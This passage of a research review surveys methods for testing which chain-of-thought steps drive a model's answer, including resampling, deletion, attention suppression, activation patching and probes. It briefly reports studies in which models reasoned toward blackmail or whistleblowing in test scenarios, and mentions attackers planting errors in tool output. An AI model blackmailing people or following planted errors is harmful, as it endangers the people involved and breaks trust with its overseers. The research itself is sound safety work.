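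The highest scores are hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so guessing would reproduce the original answer about half the time. o4-mini reproduced its original answer only 1.6% of the time when it saw a whole review and one sentence of its own reasoning. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the software could read. A missing answer would count as a changed answer in the deletion test and as a failure in the sufficiency test, raising the combined score both times. Kimi-K2.5's results without reasoning have the same problem, with a score of 3% on the reviews. The software had already misread answers on another task. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the error, Claude Opus's necessity for sorting news stories fell from 73% to 3.5%.

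The low necessity scores are more believable, because missing answers would have raised them. But they don't show that the models ignored their reasoning, since a trace can contain more than one route to the answer. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, as the two derivations of 9,900 show. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4. They argue that a trace with *k* independent routes has a necessity of at most 1/*k*, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at least 1,000 routes. The inequality actually implies at most 1,000, so it doesn't rule out two.

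Another of their experiments is more informative because it compares the same models on different kinds of invented reviews. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a review contained one clear cue and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and criticizes the acting. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. A single step seems to matter more when the rest of the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

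Most of these explanations were short, so the results don't transfer directly to long traces. Claude Opus averaged 2.8 steps on GSM8K and GPT-5.4 averaged 3.8, far fewer than in the traces used for resampling. Deleting one sentence from a four-sentence explanation removes a quarter of the text, and perhaps the only copy of an intermediate result. A long trace is more likely to repeat that result, so its steps can have low necessity even if the model couldn't have solved the problem without reasoning. A model may also write a short explanation for the reader after it has found the answer some other way. OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's full reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty could delete sentences only from the visible reply.

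### Decorative steps in long traces

Zhao and colleagues study longer traces and combine necessity and sufficiency in a different way. Their True-Thinking Score uses the model's confidence in its final answer when it has to answer immediately after a step. They measure the step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors in their numbers:

Necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

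Sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

A step with no numbers to alter is deleted instead. The second measurement, sufficiency, helps to detect backup steps. Suppose that altering the second derivation of 9,900 lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the first derivation is intact, but from 0.70 to 0.30 when the first is wrong. Necessity is then only 0.02, but sufficiency is 0.40, and the combined score is 0.21.

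Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", and recalculates the same value more precisely. Each sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

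The label "decorative" fits that check better than it fits many other low-scoring steps. Early in a trace, the model may have almost no confidence in its eventual answer whether or not a step is intact, in which case the step scores close to zero. Sentence 13 of the 66666 trace would probably score this low despite its high counterfactual importance. The score depends on the model's immediate answers, which may also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores later in traces.

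They also tested the scores by pruning. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B could still answer most of the problems it had solved with the full traces, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. As with single deletions, a correct answer after pruning shows that the remaining text was enough to produce the answer, but not that the model could have written that text without the deleted steps.

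A training experiment comes closer to testing this. After Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces, it averaged 488 tokens on MATH problems instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The model learned to do without about a third of the text, but it may have learned to do some of the removed work without writing it down, so the result doesn't prove that the text had no function before training.

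### Sharing credit among redundant steps

Deleting one step at a time gives no credit to steps that back each other up. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by testing a step in combination with every possible set of the others. For a trace with *n* steps, let v(S) be the model's confidence in the answer when only the steps in the set S are visible. The value of step *i* is:

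φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain step *i*. The formula gives the same result as revealing the steps in every possible order and averaging how much confidence rises when step *i* appears.

Suppose the model's confidence in 9,901 is 0.2 when it is given neither derivation of 9,900, and 1 when it is given either or both. Whichever derivation is added first raises confidence by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each is added first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Deleting one derivation at a time would give both a score of zero.

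Gao applied this idea to the numbers in a short solution, replacing some of them with underscores and measuring how the probability of each later number changed. If a model took the most common value among three copies, each copy would receive a third of the credit. On one example, credit was spread most widely for GPT-4, less widely for GPT-3.5, and least widely for an older model. This could help explain why changing one number misled GPT-4 less often, but a single example is weak evidence.

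Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations and each additional step doubles the number. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) estimates the values from a sample of combinations, but for the worked examples in a prompt rather than the model's own trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) uses a different causal model that needs a number of runs proportional to the number of steps.

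A comment on Gao's post objects that Shapley values treat the steps as if they could come in any order. The method can keep the visible steps in their original order. But Shapley values solve the redundancy problem by relying even more heavily on text the model would not have written, since many of the combinations would be strange traces, such as a conclusion without any of its working.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

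Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters. They call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they tried to discourage the model with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested a pause or proposed an alternative.

The team wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand, took some from other models, and took others from the same model's traces on different runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They first intervened at the five points in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, then found a similar pattern at random points.

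The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behavior completely in some cases. Macar and colleagues also looked at the text immediately around each insertion in the blackmail scenario:

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Model mentions it but keeps its plan | Model changes its plan |
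|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often, but it changed its plan at nearly the same rate in all four conditions. The outcomes differed much more, perhaps because a changed plan isn't necessarily a better one. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning shifted from Kyle's passcode to how to exploit the affair.

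The model's next words depend only on the preceding text, so a handwritten sentence and a resampled one with exactly the same words would have the same effect. The difference must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit the text before them. A handwritten "I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere, while a sentence the model writes at that point may raise a specific objection or begin a new plan. Both can pass a filter for similar meaning. The experiment shows that tests that use generic or borrowed sentences can badly underestimate the effect of a thought in context, but some of the gap may come from the extra content of the resampled sentences.

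Jia and Mu give a good reason to use off-policy edits anyway. Models increasingly work with text they did not write, including results from software tools, retrieved documents and reasoning from other models. Some of that text will be wrong, and an attacker may have planted some of it. To find out whether a model will follow such an error, researchers have to insert one, whether or not the model would have made it itself. However, Jia and Mu put their errors in the model's own reasoning. A tool's output is usually labeled with its source, and a model might be more or less likely to follow an error there than in its own words. A closer test would put the error where the tool's output normally appears.

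### Choosing a test and reading a null result

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Did this step lead the model towards its answer? | Resample from the step |
| Does the finished trace still support the answer without this step? | Delete the step and keep the rest |
| Do several steps back each other up? | Delete them together, or estimate Shapley values |
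| Would a particular thought change what the model does? | Resample until the model writes that thought itself |
| Will the model follow an error from outside? | Insert the error in the form in which it would arrive |

If an edit doesn't change the answer, it helps to check first whether the model can answer from the question alone or had already reached an answer. In either case, as with resampling, the test provides little evidence about the step. It also helps to try an edit that should change the answer, such as changing every statement of the final result. If that has no effect either, the model is probably solving the problem again from the question.

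The answer may also stay the same because the trace contains other copies of the step's result. A search will find the obvious ones, which can then be removed together with the step. If the model continued writing after the edit, the continuation may also show it correcting the error, which means it did process the step even though the answer didn't change. If none of these explanations applies and the finding holds over many runs, the edit probably has little effect on this answer. Calling the step decorative requires more evidence, such as a resampling test that also finds no effect.

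A changed answer needs checking too. Rewording the step without changing its meaning shows how often editing the text is enough to change the answer, and reading some of the replies shows whether they contain an answer. When Jia and Mu inserted confident wrong answers into Llama's GSM8K solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty because Llama treated the inserted sentence as the final answer and stopped writing. Jia and Mu counted these cases as error propagation but left them out of their main results, because an empty reply doesn't show that the model used the wrong step in its reasoning.

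## Testing a step inside the model

Resampling and editing change the text of a trace. With an open model, researchers can also keep the text fixed and change what the network computes when it processes a step. Many of these tests use attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that wrote the 66666 trace, passes each token through 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads. A head gives a weight to the current token and to every token before it, and these weights add up to 1. It then collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds it to the current token's activations. An earlier sentence can affect the network's predictions at a later one only through attention, so attention is a natural place to look for load-bearing steps.

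### Receiver heads

Some heads spread their weight widely, while others concentrate it on a few earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the second kind receiver heads and find them as follows:

1. Average a head's weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences, which gives the attention from each sentence to each earlier one.
2. Score each sentence by the average attention it gets from later sentences, leaving out its closest neighbours.
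3. Calculate the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few sentences score far above the rest.
4. Average the kurtosis over all traces and keep the heads with the highest values.

Kurtosis is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, where x is a sentence's score, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. If a head gave all its attention to one sentence out of a hundred, the kurtosis would be 98. Scores that followed a bell curve would have a kurtosis of 3.

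The same heads tend to have high kurtosis on different problems. When the team split the problems in half, the heads' kurtosis in one half correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis in the other. The top 16 heads also attend to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though randomly chosen heads reach 0.45. These heads attend most to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to calculations. In the 66666 trace, they attend strongly to sentences that start a calculation or state a result. These sentences divide the trace into stages, such as the decimal conversion in sentences 13 to 33 and the search for a mistake from sentence 42.

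A sentence's position affects its score in two ways. Each token's weights add up to 1, so later tokens divide their attention among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. A head might give half its attention to each of two sentences that stand out by sentence 20, but only a tenth to each of ten that stand out by sentence 100. But heads also attend more to recent text, and a late sentence is never far from the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, but they corrected for them only by leaving out the closest neighbours.

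Recency was a bigger problem in the legal-case replication by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz. When they averaged attention across the trace for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, recent sentences dominated. Most of the sentences that mattered under resampling got less attention than average, and the correlation between attention and importance was 0.23. They did find receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31. Bogdan and colleagues saw no such concentration in later layers when they examined the same model on mathematics, so where these heads appear may depend on the task.

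### Switching off the heads

If receiver heads help the model reason, disabling them should harm its reasoning more than disabling other heads does. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The comparison group contained the same number of heads from each layer.

| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
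|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads is significant (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. Disabling a head also removes its attention to every sentence, including those it barely attends to. The result is therefore some evidence that receiver heads are useful, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most are load-bearing.

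A follow-up post, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, tried to connect receiver heads to counterfactual importance by disabling 20 of them and measuring importance again. The importance of plans doubled and that of calculations fell, although plans should have become less important if those heads carried their influence. Disabling 20 random heads lowered the importance of most types of sentence. These results come from 12 rollouts on one problem, far too few to measure importance reliably, and disabling the receiver heads of another model, Qwen3 14B, had no significant effect. The post leaves open whether receiver heads are related to counterfactual importance at all.

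### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention suppression is a more direct test because it targets a sentence instead of a head. Bogdan and colleagues stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They keep the rest of the trace unchanged and compare the model's prediction at each token with its normal prediction. To measure the effect on a later sentence, they take the logarithm of the KL divergence between the two predictions at each of its tokens, then average the results.

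The model only has to process the existing trace once for each blocked sentence, which takes about 600,000 tokens for an average trace, compared with about 30 million for resampling. Processing existing text is also faster than generating new text, because the model can process many tokens at once.

In the 66666 trace, the team highlights five links where the effect is higher than for neighbouring pairs of sentences:

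| Blocked sentence | Affected sentence |
|---|---|
| 12: plans to check the answer of 20 bits | 43: the conversion gives 19 bits |
| 12: plans to check the answer of 20 bits | 66: leading zeros are not counted |
| 43: the conversion gives 19 bits | 65: asks why the results differ |
| 32: reaches 419,430 | 46: decides to check the calculations |
| 32: reaches 419,430 | 59: finds that the value seems correct |

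The first three links trace a correction, from a doubt about the first answer to a conflicting result and then to an explanation. The other two connect a calculation to its later check. Sentence 13 has high counterfactual importance, but none of the five links starts there. This fits the earlier suggestion that sentence 13 has a large total effect but almost no direct effect.

Some links may simply reflect repeated wording. When JeaniceK and colleagues removed sentences from legal traces, most of the effect fell on the next sentence. One of the longer links ran from sentence 3 to sentence 19, but both contained the words "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The team suspects that some such links come from induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase it has seen before. Sentences 12 and 66 of the 66666 trace both mention leading zeros, so copying could explain that link too.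 Copying is less likely to explain the link from 32 to 59, because "That seems correct" repeats nothing in the calculation.

Suppression also puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training, with one sentence blocked but all the text that followed from it still visible. The method holds the words fixed but not the activations. Blocking sentence 12 also changes what the network computes at sentences 13 to 42, and those changes can affect sentence 43. The effect is direct only in the sense that the model can't respond by writing different text.

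### How well the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the three methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They calculated it for each of the 20 traces and took the mean.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
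| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

All three comparisons with resampling measure a sentence's effect on later sentences, not its effect on the answer. Suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the correlations are too weak for one measure to replace another. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 would mean about 18% of the top tenth under one measure were also in the top tenth under the other, compared with 10% by chance. At 0.34, the share would be about 24%.

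The team considers these correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise does weaken correlations. If half the variation in each measure were random, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20. But noise can't fully explain why these correlations aren't higher, because random error would have to make up about three-quarters of the variation in both measures to shrink a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.20.

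As with sentence 13, the difference between direct and total effects probably accounts for much of the rest. Neighbouring sentences have less text between them for an effect to pass through, which fits the higher correlation at short distances. But if both methods find larger effects between close sentences, that alone will make their scores correlate, even if they disagree about every pair at a given distance. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would separate the two explanations.

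Other work has found even less agreement. JeaniceK and colleagues saw little overlap between the sentences that different measures ranked highly, though they judged this by eye and used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling and an 8-billion-parameter one for suppression. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes a method that masks parts of a trace and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Among 13,737 spans, chains of calculation were 11 times as common in the critical group as expected by chance, whereas resampling in mathematics favours plans. Although the two measures favour different steps, the masking scores are informative too, because giving more weight to high-scoring spans during training raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and reversing the weights lowered it.

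### Swapping a step's activations

Suppression shows that a sentence affects later predictions, but not which part of its content the model uses. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, addressed this with activation patching on problems where they could predict the answer each swap should produce.

Their problems are chains of lookups among invented names. To take a made-up example, a prompt might state that the guide of Morv is Tessel and the rival of Tessel is Quib, then ask for the rival of the guide of Morv. The model must write each intermediate name as a numbered step, so it writes "Tessel", then "Quib", and answers Quib. A second prompt is the same except that the guide of Morv is Pandle. Both prompts also state that the rival of Pandle is Zorm. The test of the first step then runs as follows:

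1. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations where it writes "Pandle".
2. Run the model on the first prompt up to the end of "Tessel".
3. In one layer, replace the activations at "Tessel" with the saved ones, leaving the word itself unchanged.
4. Let the model continue and check whether it answers Zorm.

If the model answers Zorm, it used the name carried by the swapped activations. Any other new answer might only mean that the swap disrupted the network. The names are invented, so the model can't know the answer from its training.

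The experiment used 250 problems with two to six lookups, or hops, and kept the runs in which the model got the right answer in the right format. For Qwen3-4B, 224 problems remained. Swaps in layer 8 produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of stated steps. Several controls help to interpret this figure:

| Control | Share giving the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Same activations, placed at a random position | 11.3% |
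| Swap at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Swap after the model has answered | 0% |
| Activations of an unrelated name from another problem | 1–15% gave that name |

The 83% is a rough ceiling, because the swap fails 17% of the time even when the model has to use the fact in the prompt. The stated steps reached about 93% of that ceiling. Swaps stopped working by layer 20 of 36, presumably because earlier layers had already copied the name to later tokens.

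Qwen3-1.7B solved only 120 of the problems, and 54.8% of its steps passed. Its pass rate fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's steps become more decorative as the problems get harder. The model could also be making more mistakes after the swap, since a longer chain leaves more lookups to get right before reaching the predicted answer. Such mistakes would usually produce some other wrong answer, and those answers made up at most 19% of the results for step swaps, so mistakes probably explain only part of the decline, unless they were concentrated in the longest problems.

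### Does editing the text overstate a step's effect?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the usual text-editing test on the same steps, replacing "Tessel" with "Pandle" in the trace itself and letting the model continue. For Qwen3-4B, the edit produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Only the edit worked in 111 cases and only the swap in 14, so the edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. The gap was 20.2 points with two hops and 6.6 with six. They conclude that editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps, and that researchers should treat editing scores as upper bounds.

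The gap is real, but it may exist because the swap is a weaker intervention. An edit changes the name at every layer, while a swap in layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. When two names contain different numbers of tokens, the swap also leaves out part of one. Either problem could make a swap fail at a step the model uses. Given the 83% ceiling, swaps might succeed at most 83% of the time even if every step were load-bearing, which would leave a gap of about five points between the two methods.

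Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the model can see an edit in its text but not a swap. They suggest that an edit may change the answer because the model rereads its altered transcript. But a model also uses its own steps by rereading them when nobody interferes, since the written name is part of its input. An edit that changes the answer is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the written words. A swap tests only whether the activations at those words in one layer carry the name forward.

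Repeating the swap at each layer, starting from the bottom, could show how much each explanation contributes. For names of equal length, a swap at the first stage, where the network converts words to numbers, is the same as an edit. The success rate should therefore start at 88.2% and fall as the original name becomes available from more layers. The two published figures fit this pattern: 78.3% at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8.

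The smaller model's steps also lose influence in longer problems with both methods. Its editing scores were 9 to 19 points above its swap scores at every length, so its editing score must have fallen from at least 77% with two hops to at most about 49% with six.

### When the model settles on an answer

A step is unlikely to change an answer that the model has already settled on. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when the model settles on its answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to a given layer's activations to show which tokens are already probable at that layer. They treated the model as committed once the right answer had a probability above 0.3. At each step, they compared whether the model was committed with whether the answer had appeared in the text.

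Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. The match rate depended more on the problems than on the model. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a set of explicit logic problems, and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves planning a path through a network of facts. Of the mismatches the team's detectors flagged, 58% were what the team calls confabulated steps, where the trace continues but the probability of the answer hardly changes.

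In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step and found a similar pattern. Models often went from changing guesses to a stable answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Small classifiers could detect this point from the activations, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

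To test whether confabulated steps mattered, Li and colleagues cut traces at those steps and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because they chose the confabulated step at which the right answer was most probable. In a better test, they kept the whole trace and replaced one step with text from another problem. Replacing a confabulated step changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the range of chance, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points.

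The results also varied by task. On a set of logical deduction problems, cutting at a confabulated step gave accuracy about 8 points higher than cutting nearby, but on competition mathematics it made no difference. On PrOntoQA, replacing such a step with unrelated text lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. A stable answer probability is therefore not enough to show that a step is dispensable.

The team also looked for large jumps in the answer's probability that the text didn't reflect, which they called hidden reasoning. They expected these jumps to mark load-bearing computation, so that cutting the trace there would reduce accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with a nearby cut and 16.1 points higher than with a random one. They attribute this to the jump marking the end of the work, after which the model no longer needs the rest of the trace.

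However, cutting a trace tests the text after the cut and gives little evidence about the step just before it. In a follow-up with 73 traces, Li and colleagues compared cuts before and after the jump. Relative to nearby cuts, cutting before the jump lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which could be chance, and cutting after it raised accuracy by 13.7 points. Keeping the jump seems to have helped, so the original idea may be partly right. The step where the jump occurs could be load-bearing even though the text after it is not.

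Models also don't always commit to an answer early. JeaniceK and colleagues interrupted R1-Distill-Llama-8B after each sentence of a legal trace and asked for a verdict. The model's preference moved back and forth as the trace went through the evidence, and sometimes changed in the last few sentences. They focused on ambiguous cases, where we would expect a model to settle later.

### Predicting importance from activations

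If the network's activations indicate which steps matter, a small classifier, or probe, could find those steps without rollouts. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on five reasoning models, using mathematics problems that the models could solve only with written reasoning. They defined a step as important if removing it stopped the model from reaching the right answer. To find such steps, they ranked the steps in each trace by how strongly small changes to them would affect later predictions. They then removed steps, starting with the lowest-ranked, for as long as the remaining steps still led to the answer.

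The probe receives the activations of one step, averaged over its tokens, and classifies the step as important or removable. It was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. The baselines help show where this accuracy comes from:

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations, with the question and earlier steps in view | At least 80% |
| Activations, with only the step in view | 10–20 points lower |
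| Text, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 60% |
| Position, length and other surface features | Above chance, but well below the probe |

A step's activations can't depend on text the model hasn't written yet, so the probe makes its prediction before the later steps exist. Probes trained on a different model's activations were about as accurate, which suggests they detect something about the reasoning itself, not just a quirk of the model that wrote it.

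The labels are weaker than the probe's accuracy suggests. The ranking that produced them left between 18% and 31% of the steps, depending on the model and problems, while removing steps in random order left between 22% and 33%. The ranking beat random order in nine of ten comparisons, but usually by only a few points. The team also left out steps that were influential enough to pass the first stage but turned out to be removable, and those were probably the hardest to classify. Because the labels depend on removal, not resampling, even a perfect version of this probe might miss a step like sentence 13 of the 66666 trace.

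*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* comes closer to replacing resampling, because its probes predict resampling scores from activations that the model produces anyway as it writes. This reduces the computation by many orders of magnitude, but the probes would probably have to be retrained with more resampling for a new kind of task. JeaniceK and colleagues trained probes to detect a model's current verdict. In new legal cases, these probes matched the model's preference for up to 95% of sentences, but their results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor.

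The paper also argues that if probes can predict importance, resampling must be measuring something real in the model's computation. That is plausible, but a probe could do fairly well just by recognizing sentence types. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify their eight types from the last layer's activations, with an average F1 of 0.71. Plans have higher counterfactual importance than calculations on average, so a probe that could only tell them apart would still predict importance better than chance. Ranking plans against other plans from similar positions would be a harder test.

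Steps that look alike are a similar test for classifiers that read only the text. Du and colleagues describe two self-checking sentences from a geometry solution that seem equally important but had different effects under resampling. The language models they trained to find consequential steps from the text did reasonably well on traces with wrong answers but poorly on traces with right ones.

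## Whether discourse structure finds the steps that drive the answer

A discourse graph could in principle separate two steps that look alike, because it records how each connects to the rest of the trace. But the graph comes from reading the text, so its connections may not match how the model uses its steps. Of the studies discussed so far, *ReasoningFlow* comes closest to testing whether they do.

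### Predicting discourse links from attention

Lee and colleagues took traces that already had graphs and used Bogdan and colleagues' attention suppression method to measure how much blocking attention to one node changes what the model predicts at a later node. They then used these scores to predict the graph's edges, on the assumption that a strong effect between two nodes means they should share an edge. Ranking all pairs by score and accepting more and more of them gives a curve of precision (the share of accepted pairs that have an edge) against recall (the share of all edges that are among the accepted pairs).

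Lee and colleagues plotted these curves for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B, each on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. On QwQ's AIME traces, the suppression scores beat random guessing. But in all four combinations of model and dataset, the scores did no better than a rule that ignores content and links each node to the few just before it. They conclude that the match between scores and edges comes mainly from the distance between nodes.

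Random guessing is a very weak baseline here. QwQ's AIME traces average 456 nodes, which makes over 100,000 pairs, and a node has between one and two incoming edges on average, so fewer than 1% of pairs have an edge. If even a third of nodes built on the node just before them, linking every node to its predecessor would be right 33% of the time.

The graphs may also favour the nearest-node rule, because the labelling model's prompt includes a note that the source of an edge is usually close to its destination. The note is probably true, but it will tend to make the model pick a nearby source when several would do.

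To see whether labelling errors explained the mismatch, the team took the top 0.01% of pairs by suppression score, about ten pairs in an average QwQ trace on AIME, and inspected 30 that had no edge in the graph. In 23% of cases the graph was wrong, and in the other 77% the two nodes either had no connection or were more than one edge apart. The 77% figure combines two cases with different implications. Attention can skip over a node, so a high score for two nodes joined by a short path doesn't conflict with the graph. The team also didn't inspect pairs that had an edge but showed no effect.

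The result is weaker evidence against discourse structure than it first appears. It concerns links between steps, and a graph could get every link right and still predict poorly which steps change the answer. It also relies on suppression, which agrees only weakly with resampling, and the graphs' edges come from a labelling model that often disagrees with human annotators. The mismatch could come from errors in the graphs or the suppression scores, or from a real difference between the two kinds of structure.

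Testing each type of edge separately would help narrow this down. The rule that links every conclusion to all earlier conclusions on the same question creates long edges that the network may not need. But an infer edge marks a premise that the model should need, so the mismatch is more serious if suppression can't distinguish infer edges from other pairs at the same distance.

### Wrong steps with no path to the answer

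Lee and colleagues also used the graphs to trace mistakes. They used a language model to judge whether each reasoning node was correct, given the earlier nodes within two edges of it. They reviewed 153 of the errors the model flagged and found that 61% were clear errors and another 19% were errors to some extent. They then checked whether each wrong node had a path to a conclusion, and whether the answer it led to was right.

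| Model and questions | Wrong steps | No path to an answer | Path to a right answer | Path to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
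| Average of the six rows | | 79.6% | 6.0% | 14.4% |

The averages in the last row give GPT-oss's 61 errors on AIME as much weight as QwQ's 3,398 on GPQA. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weighting. The two non-reasoning models had much lower shares of unconnected errors on GPQA (39.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% for DeepSeek-V3). But on AIME, DeepSeek-V3's share was 90.0%, slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1's.

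The first percentage column is also more reliable than the other two. When GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as annotator for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors with no path barely moved, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share leading to a right one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%.

A path in the graph means that a reader can trace the answer's support back to a step. But a step can affect the answer without supporting it, so some of the four in five mistakes with no path to the answer may still influence it.

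An error can affect the answer by prompting a correction, even if no path of infer and execute edges connects the two. In the 66666 trace, no such path leads from the wrong answer of 20 bits in sentence 8 to the 19 in sentence 41, but the model converts the number to decimal only to check the 20. Of the 30 unconnected errors that Lee and colleagues inspected by hand, a third were mistakes the model later corrected. Across their data, 20% of corrected steps went on to support a right final answer, compared with 5% of the original versions.

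Another 40% of the inspected errors belonged to strategies that the model had abandoned. Such strategies have no path to the answer by definition, but accuracy rose when Feng and colleagues deleted failed branches, which indicates that they can still do harm.

A path also doesn't prove that a step had an effect. Both derivations of 9,900 in the earlier example could have a path to 9,901, even though deleting either one changes nothing.

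### How well people judge the links

Perhaps the graphs fail because the labelling model reads traces badly, and people would do better. The volunteers tested by Levy and colleagues, who scored 29% where guessing would give 25%, suggest otherwise, but the way the team built the questions affects how much this result means:

1. They collected 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 GSM8K problems, and chose target sentences from early in each trace.
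2. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable token, so chance played no part.
3. A language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. A score of 2 or less counted as a change, a score of 8 or more counted as no change, and the team discarded everything in between.
4. Each question offered one sentence whose deletion had changed the target and three whose deletion had not.

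Participants also saw, as a hint, the first few words of the sentence the model wrote instead. All 80 had a degree and English as their first language, and they earned bonuses for high scores. They spent about 52 seconds on each question, and nobody got more than 48% right. Taking longer, having a background in science, or having experience with AI made no difference to scores.

Pooling the participants' judgments helped somewhat. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was right 40% of the time according to the paper's body, or 42% according to its abstract. At 40%, it was right on 10 of the 25 questions, and random choices would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Participants may have some skill when they agree, but this result isn't enough to establish it.

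The results also depended on which model wrote the trace. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. With only about 25 questions for each model, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

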